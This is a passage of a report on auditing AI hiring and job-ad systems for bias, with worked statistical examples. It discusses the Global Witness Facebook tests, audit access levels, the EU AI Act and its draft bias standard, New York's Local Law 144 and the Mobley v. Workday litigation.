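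An employer that rents a hiring tool will seldom learn which models the provider is considering, so it can rarely use this method. It can more easily keep its test CVs and pass criteria and repeat the test on each new version. To do so, it needs a contract that requires the provider to announce updates and keep the old version running until the employer has finished testing. The method is more useful to a regulator or a provider's own auditors, who can find out the provider's plans. Even for them, it covers only a change of model, not a change in who applies, because the guarantees hold for people like those in the original sample.

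### New applicants, a new threshold and an uneven recruiter

Adel and colleagues advise evaluating a system for the context in which it will be deployed. That context can change even if the software doesn't. In the following table, each row after the first shows one change in how the employer uses the tool.

| | Group A shortlisted | Group B shortlisted | Qualified people shortlisted, A | Qualified people shortlisted, B |
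|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 45% | 31% | 80% | 80% |
| More foreign qualifications in group B | 45% | 27% | 80% | 67% |
| Threshold of 75 instead of 60 | 32% | 18% | 60% | 50% |
| Recruiter removes people unevenly | 41% | 22% | 72% | 56% |

In the second row, the employer has opened a warehouse in a city with many recent immigrants. When the employer tested the tool, 30 of the 300 qualified people in group B had foreign qualifications. The tool found 15 of those 30 and 225 of the other 270, for a total of 240, or 80%. At the new warehouse, 150 of the 300 have foreign qualifications. The tool still finds half of them and five-sixths of the rest, but the total is now 75 + 125 = 200, or 67%. The difference between the groups has grown from zero to 13 points.

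The tool's accuracy for all 2,000 applicants falls only from 86% to 84%, so someone watching accuracy alone would hardly notice the change. Ajarra and Basu define learning stability as the difference between a model's error rates in two environments, which here is two percentage points.

The employer could have predicted the problem if its test report had given separate results for people with foreign qualifications. Half of 83% plus half of 50% is 67%. But the 50% figure is based on 30 people, so sampling error alone makes it uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. An employer that expects a group of applicants to grow should include extra CVs from that group in the test.

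In the third row, the employer has more applicants than it can interview and raises the threshold to 75. Suppose 300 of the 500 qualified people in group A (60%) score above 75, but only 150 of the 300 in group B (50%) do, and 4% of the unqualified people in each group do too. The tool treated qualified people equally at a threshold of 60 because equal shares of them happened to score above it. If the employer can see the scores, it can calculate the results for any threshold from a single test, but if it sees only shortlists, it has to run the test again at each threshold.

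In the last row, the tool, its settings and the applicants stay the same. The tool shortlists 450 people from group A and 310 from group B. A recruiter then reads the shortlist and removes 10% of the people from group A and 30% of those from group B, whether or not they are qualified. That leaves 405 and 217, and the ratio of the selection rates falls from 0.69 to 0.54. No test of the tool could reveal this, because the recruiter introduced the new bias. A recruiter could also reduce bias, for instance by reading the CVs of everyone with foreign qualifications whom the tool rejected. To find out which is happening, the employer has to record the tool's recommendation and the recruiter's decision separately.

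### Facebook's job adverts

Facebook's system for selecting who sees an advert keeps learning after the system is launched, so a test beforehand can't include everything that later affects its selections. The campaign group Global Witness tested the system in use in 2022 and 2023. It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral wording and pictures, paid Facebook to show them, and checked about a week later who had seen them. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, described this method in an interview for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*.

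When Global Witness placed job adverts on Facebook in France, women made up 93% of the audience for preschool teaching jobs but 6% for mechanics' jobs. Across all the countries in the study, men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs, and women 78.6% of the audience for stereotypically female jobs, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. According to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, Global Witness had not targeted either sex, and Meta had stopped advertisers in France and the Netherlands from doing so in job adverts. The gap therefore arose when Facebook chose whom to show the adverts to.

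MediaLaws explains that the algorithm learns from what users click on. This can create a large gap, as an invented and much simpler system shows. The system first shows an ad for a mechanic's job to equal numbers of men and women, and 3% of the men and 2% of the women click. It then divides the next batch of views in proportion to the clicks, so men get 60%. After five such adjustments at the same click rates, men get 88% of the views. Someone who tested the system before launch would have seen an even split.

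The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary was indirectly discriminating by sex. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, says the Institute accepted Global Witness's research as enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to neutralise what it finds. Meta had acknowledged that the algorithm can use a person's gender. According to Anadolu Ajansı, it argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Global Witness had also found differences by age, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. The ruling is not legally binding, though Dotto reports that a court would have to consider it if the case went further.

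France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion about sex on 10 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The Defender recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. NDTV quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

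Napolitano reports that Meta defended showing adverts to the people most interested in them by comparing this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. The comparison is weak when the advert is for a job. Anyone can pick up a sports magazine, but a woman who is never shown the mechanic's job on Facebook doesn't know she has missed it. Targeting by interest can also make the gap in who sees an advert larger than the gap in interest. In the invented example, men made 60% of the clicks when equal numbers of men and women saw the advert, but they ended up with 88% of the views.

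A hiring tool could develop a bias in a similar way if its provider regularly retrained it on recruiters' decisions. The recruiter who removes 30% of group B from the shortlist would then train the tool to score group B lower. An employer should ask whether the tool learns from use. If it does, the employer can ask the provider to switch off the learning between tests.

### What other evidence adds

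Global Witness ran a black-box test on Facebook's live system, without access to its code or data. The same method might have found nothing before launch. Some questions therefore remain open because of when a test takes place, and more access would not answer them.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that what a test can show also depends on how much access the testers have. Outside testers can't try every input, so they can miss unusual failures. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a hiring product filters out some CVs before a model scores the rest, an outside tester sees only the combined result. A system may also pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its reasoning remains biased.

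A tool can pass a test before deployment because two biases cancel out. Suppose it takes six points off for a long career gap, which 5% of the men and 30% of the women have, and adds 1.5 points to every woman's score. The deduction lowers the average by 0.3 points for men and 1.8 for women, and the bonus brings the women's average loss back to 0.3. Comparing average scores would not reveal either bias. If an employer then used the tool for school leavers, none of whom had a career gap, every woman would have a 1.5-point advantage. A paired test could reveal the bonus without access to the scoring rules, but only if someone thought to run one. An auditor who could read the rules would see both the deduction and the bonus.

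Casper and colleagues divide the additional evidence into two kinds. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how developers built a system and how people will use it, including training data, documentation and internal test results. If the training data for the shortlisting tool contained only a dozen CVs with foreign qualifications, the employer would know where to test more thoroughly. Records of how the provider labelled past applicants would show whether the tool had learned to imitate earlier recruiters. And if the documentation shows that the provider developed the tool for office jobs, an employer filling warehouse jobs has less reason to rely on the provider's own test results.

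White-box access to the model lets auditors search for failures more efficiently and study which internal processes produce a result. They can also retrain the model slightly to see whether it has a hidden harmful ability. Karvonen and Marks used white-box access to reduce the race and sex gaps they had found in language models. For an employer, this access is mainly useful for explaining and repairing a bias. Auditors can't use it to learn anything about next year's applicants or what the recruiter will do.

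In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) think auditors should have at least black-box access. They acknowledge that this is sometimes insufficient, because it can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. But they think auditors often don't need access to everything that went into a system, and they see several advantages in testing from outside.

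Black-box testing examines the system's own behavior. If a tool rejects a CV with a woman's name and accepts the same CV with a man's, it has treated the two differently, whatever its developers intended. Training data is less direct evidence. A dataset with few women may produce a biased model, unless the developers corrected for the imbalance. Black-box tests also let the provider keep its code and data secret, and they are cheap enough to repeat often. The same test still works after the provider changes its model or training method, so an employer can use it to check updates.

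Trade secrets are a weaker reason for keeping auditors out than providers may suggest. Casper and colleagues describe ways to protect them, such as legal agreements, secure rooms, and software that lets an auditor run analyses on a model without being able to copy it. But these measures take time and money, and they work only if the provider cooperates.

A better argument for outside testing is that the tester can be independent of the provider. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, who are hired by the organisation they audit, from third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and campaign groups, who are not. A third party can often test a system without asking permission, as Global Witness did by buying adverts. If only tests done with privileged access counted as evidence, providers would have more control over who could criticise them.

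Casper and colleagues' argument is also stronger for some problems than for others. They write largely about advanced general-purpose models, where one rare failure could be dangerous. A tester with enough suitable CVs can detect an average difference between men and women in a hiring tool's outputs, but may miss a failure that affects only a rare combination of characteristics. Outside tests should therefore remain the main evidence about how a hiring tool treats people, while data and documentation help the employer choose what to test. Internal access is worth demanding when testing reveals a gap that nobody can explain, or when so many employers use the tool that a rare failure would affect many people. As Casper and colleagues recommend, the test report should always state what access the auditors had.

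None of this evidence covers the employer's own applicants and recruiters. The employer can learn about them only from real use, and can start with a trial in which the tool scores real applicants but recruiters don't see the scores. This shows whether the new applicants resemble the test cases without letting the tool affect anyone. In a second stage, recruiters can see the scores for a random half of the applicants, and the employer can compare the recruiters' decisions about the two halves.

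A trial doesn't by itself show how many qualified people the tool rejects, and neither do the tool's scores. The employer can estimate the number by interviewing a random sample of the rejected applicants. If the tool rejects 690 people in group B, and 9 of a random 100 turn out to be qualified, the employer can estimate that it rejected roughly 62 qualified people from that group.

The law requires some monitoring after the trial. According to Napolitano, the draft European standard on bias requires tests of a system's data and output but only recommends testing its real-world outcomes. An employer that wants to detect a change in its applicants or a recruiter who treats applicants unevenly may therefore have to do more than the standard requires. It should compare the groups at each step, from application to interview to job offer, and repeat the comparison after any change to the tool,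 the threshold or the places where it advertises. Monitoring detects bias only after it has affected someone, so the employer should also keep rejected applications for as long as privacy law allows. It can then reconsider anyone who lost an interview because of a fault.

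## How test evidence counts in law

A bias test can also serve as legal evidence. European Union law will require the provider of a hiring tool to test it for bias before selling it. In the United States, such evidence mostly matters after a rejected applicant sues, although New York City requires an audit and makes employers publish the results.

### The route to the European market

CV-sorting software is high-risk under the AI Act. Some providers in the high-risk areas can declare that their system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The provider of the shortlisting tool can't use this exception, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring applicants on their suitability is profiling.

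Article 10 contains the main duties on bias. Paragraph 2(f) requires the provider to examine its training, validation and test data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Paragraph 2(g) requires suitable measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Paragraph 3, which Davenport quotes in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, requires the data to be "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's purpose. These duties concern data, and none sets a maximum difference between groups in the tool's shortlists.

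Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The provider of the uneven tool would have to declare something like its 94.1% overall accuracy, but might argue that it need not give a separate figure for people with foreign qualifications. If a tool keeps learning after its release, Article 15 also requires the provider to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

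The provider records all this in technical documentation, which must describe the test data and the measures used, including measures of potentially discriminatory effects, and contain dated and signed test reports. A provider that builds its tool on another company's language model may need that company's help to write this documentation. The amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the model's supplier will give.

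The provider of a hiring tool then carries out the conformity assessment alone, by checking its own quality management system, documentation and development process against the Act. No one outside the company has to see the shortlisting tool's test results before it goes on sale. After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark found on other regulated products, and registers the tool in an EU database. According to the European Union's 2026 amendment, outside assessors are currently relevant to only one of the uses listed in Annex III, biometric systems such as face recognition.

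A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if the tool keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. An employer therefore can't assume that every update has gone through a new assessment.

### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and the other uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The main reasons given in the amendment are the late delivery of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

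Tools already on the market are exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a version of its tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that version to new customers without a conformity assessment, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private employers have no such deadline.

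This gives providers a reason to release products before December 2027 and then change them as little as possible, even if a change would make them fairer. In 2028, a tool can be lawfully on the European market without anyone having assessed it under the Act, so a buyer should ask when the provider first sold the version on offer.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

Testing for bias can require data that privacy law restricts. The amendment's new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also extends this permission, which previously covered only those providers, to deployers, such as the employer, and to providers of other systems. Article 4a already applies, so providers can use it to prepare for 2027.

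The article sets six conditions. The user must:

1. show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
2. limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
3. control and document who has access;
4. keep the data from other parties;
5. delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
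6. record why the processing was strictly necessary.

Under the first condition, a provider that only wants to know whether ethnic-sounding names change the score should use invented CVs. Invented CVs can't show how many real applicants from each ethnic group have a career gap, so a provider studying this has a better case for using real data. Sex and age aren't special categories, so an employer doesn't need Article 4a to compare applicants by sex or age, although ordinary privacy law still applies.

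Two of the conditions can make good testing harder. The ban on access by other parties seems to make it hard to give the data to an independent auditor, though an employer could still share totals for large groups. If the employer deletes the data after correcting a bias, it has to collect new data to test the next version.

Article 4a also states that it doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias. An employer can therefore comply with it by never checking.

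### What a harmonised standard does

The Act describes in general terms what a provider must achieve, and technical standards are supposed to set out how. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. If it then cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity. This means, according to the Commission's request to the standards bodies, that authorities must presume the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

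The presumption can be rebutted, and a provider may show compliance without following the standard. But following a standard has a large practical advantage, because an authority that objects must then explain why the standard wasn't enough. According to Digital Policy Alert, EN 18286, the standard on quality management systems, began to create this presumption on 14 October 2026. It covers how providers organise their work, so following it creates no presumption that a tool meets the requirements on bias.

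The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that a working draft circulated in March 2026, and Napolitano reports that public comment opened in October. The quality management standard reached the Official Journal about nine months after its public comment period ended. If the comment period for the bias standard ends early in 2027 and the remaining steps take as long, the standard will arrive only weeks before the duties begin.

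According to Napolitano, the draft requires a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, the provider must choose and justify a measure and must set its tolerances before testing. The results go into a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The provider has to show that the system is acceptable, as in equivalence testing, so a small and inconclusive test counts against the provider.

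The improved version of the shortlisting tool could pass such a test. The provider might list men and women as groups, choose true positive rates as its measure and set a tolerance of five points, which the tool would narrowly meet. The 14-point gap in selection rates wouldn't matter if the provider had good enough reasons for choosing true positive rates. The Charter doesn't list foreign qualifications, but it does list ethnic origin, so a careful provider would probably also test how the tool treats people with foreign qualifications.

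*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, summarises the draft's scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Taken alone, this wording would let companies exclude a bias they want, such as a preference for applicants under 40. Starting from the Charter's list should prevent the most blatant cases, because the list includes age. The final text should state plainly that a company can't make a bias acceptable by writing it into the specification.

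### Should providers assess themselves?

Napolitano objects that most high-risk systems will reach the market without an external audit. The provider of the shortlisting tool would choose the groups, the measure, the tolerance and the test CVs, and then judge the result. The provider could make an unfavourable choice at any of these steps look reasonable, and rejected applicants would have no way of knowing because they can't see the bias profile.

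One reply is that there aren't yet enough qualified assessors, and requiring them for every hiring tool would delay good products as well as bad ones. Outside assessors also have little incentive to be strict if the provider chooses and pays them. Under self-assessment, the provider at least formally takes responsibility for the result and risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

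Authorities can also check the provider's work later. Under the amended Article 77, a national equality body can obtain a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. If the documents aren't enough to show whether the tool discriminates, the equality body can ask that authority to organise a technical test. This could be a black-box test using CVs the provider has never seen.

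These powers answer the objection only if someone uses them. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for equality bodies, lists unclear thresholds and missing data among the obstacles they face. An equality body also needs grounds to suspect a particular tool, and an applicant who sees only a rejection can provide few. Self-assessment would be easier to defend if providers had to publish the main figures from the bias profile, because buyers, journalists and applicants could then help identify which tools to investigate.

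### Should standards bodies settle questions of rights?

The acceptable size of a difference between groups is partly a moral and legal question. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and experts whose employers will have to follow the standards do much of the work in their committees. *Standardised bias?* discusses the limits of such bodies in terms of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights.

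A non-governmental organisation took a similar complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted public access to the committees' minutes and working documents, and better representation of society's interests. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, since the Commission had taken concrete steps. But she also asked the Commission to do more to open up the process, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows.

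Defenders of the system can point out that the Commission reviews each standard before citing it and that outsiders do take part. CEN-CENELEC reports that the European Trade Union Confederation submitted proposals on the bias draft during a five-week consultation. Courts also make the final decision on discrimination claims, whatever a standard contains.

The draft sets no tolerance, and so largely avoids the question of rights. This answers the complaint that a private committee is deciding how much inequality is acceptable, but it leaves the decision to each provider, which has even less right to make it. Legislators could set a minimum for the most serious uses, for example that a hiring tool must find qualified people in every large group at nearly the same rate. Engineers could then decide how to measure it, which standards committees do well.

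### New York City and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, puts the main duty on the employer. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have been involved in developing or using the tool and can't have a financial interest in its provider.

The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer publishes a summary on its website and must tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

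The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the ratio would be useful evidence for applicants' lawyers. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or show whether the tool finds qualified people. The figures based on the median may also differ a good deal from the results at the employer's own threshold.

Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to applicants. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 reports and 13 notices. The others may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer whose recruiters make the final choice may conclude that it doesn't have to publish anything.

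Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's regulator had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Requiring independent audits is therefore not enough to correct the faults of self-assessment if companies can decide that the law doesn't apply to them and nobody checks.

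Colorado took an approach closer to the EU's. Its 2024 law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Companies that carried out the prescribed steps, including impact assessments for deployers, would gain a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Following NIST's voluntary framework could also support a defence, which would have given the framework some legal force. In 2025, after failing to agree on changes, legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. Because the law was still under revision, the 2024 text is a poor guide to what Colorado employers must do now.

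### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday*, the Californian lawsuit over Workday's screening software, shows how evidence of bias counts when no regulator has asked for it. According to Duane Morris, a law firm that represents employers, the plaintiffs allege discrimination based on race, age and disability. Their federal claims rest on disparate impact.

Workday's customers do the hiring, so the court had to decide whether applicants could sue the company that supplies the software. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency, because nothing suggested that the company recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' "agent", since they had plausibly delegated the task of rejecting and advancing applicants to it. A provider therefore can't assume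 that its customers will bear all the legal risk.

In May 2025, the court provisionally let the age claims go forward as a collective action, even though the applicants had sought different jobs at different companies, which may have used the software in different ways (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). According to HR Dive, Workday has since argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held.

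Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that in the ruling of 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin granted part of Workday's motion to dismiss but allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. She found the link to California strong enough because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates its screening tools there. State-law claims matter more now that the federal government is retreating from disparate-impact cases. Fisher Phillips expects more enforcement to come from state agencies and private lawsuits as a result.

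The court hasn't decided whether the software discriminates, and in November 2026 Workday was still asking it to block a class action. According to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, plaintiffs claiming disparate impact first have to identify a specific practice with a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. The plaintiffs can still win by identifying an alternative that the employer refused to adopt and that serves the employer equally well without a significant effect on the group.

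Getting the figures can be the hardest part. CDF Labor Law (2026) describes a ruling that Workday didn't have to hand over its customers' data, because its contracts didn't give it enough control over that data. The court also held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's internal bias tests, since its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. So a provider can test its tool thoroughly and keep the results from the people it may have harmed. Privilege encourages companies to look for problems without fear of creating evidence against themselves, but a provider that advertises its tool as unbiased should have to show the tests behind the claim.

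The judge reminded both sides that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value", which helps applicants who have only partial hiring records or a limited outside test.

### The same tool under both systems

Suppose the provider sells the improved shortlisting tool to an employer with offices in Paris and New York. Group A is men and group B is women. The tool shortlists 45% of the men and 31% of the women, and it shortlists 80% of the qualified people in each group.

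| | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | New York City's Local Law 144 | American disparate-impact lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | The provider | An independent auditor, for the employer | The applicants, then the defendant |
| When | Before sale | Within the year before use | After rejections |
| Main figures | Under the draft standard, those the provider justifies, such as 80% and 80% | 45% and 31%, a ratio of 0.69 | 45% and 31% |
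| Likely result | The tool can go on sale | The employer can use the tool | The defendant has to justify the gap |
| What the public sees | The registration, declaration and instructions for use | The selection rates and ratio | Whatever the court files reveal |

In Paris, the employer would have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, but they wouldn't learn about the 14-point gap unless the provider mentioned it in the instructions. In New York, applicants would see the gap but not the equal true positive rates, which are the provider's best argument that the tool treats qualified people alike.

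A small sample can hurt the applicants in an American court, but it hurts the provider under the European draft. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, chance can't plausibly explain the gap, so an American court would probably expect a justification. If 60 of each applied and the tool shortlisted 27 men and 19 women, the ratio would be about the same, but the p-value would be 0.13 and the applicants might fail at the first step. Under the European draft, a provider with so few test results would fail to show that its tool was acceptable.

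The uneven tool could get through all three. New York's audit has no category for people with foreign qualifications. A European provider might not think to include them, and in an American lawsuit the 40 applicants would first have to discover what they had in common.
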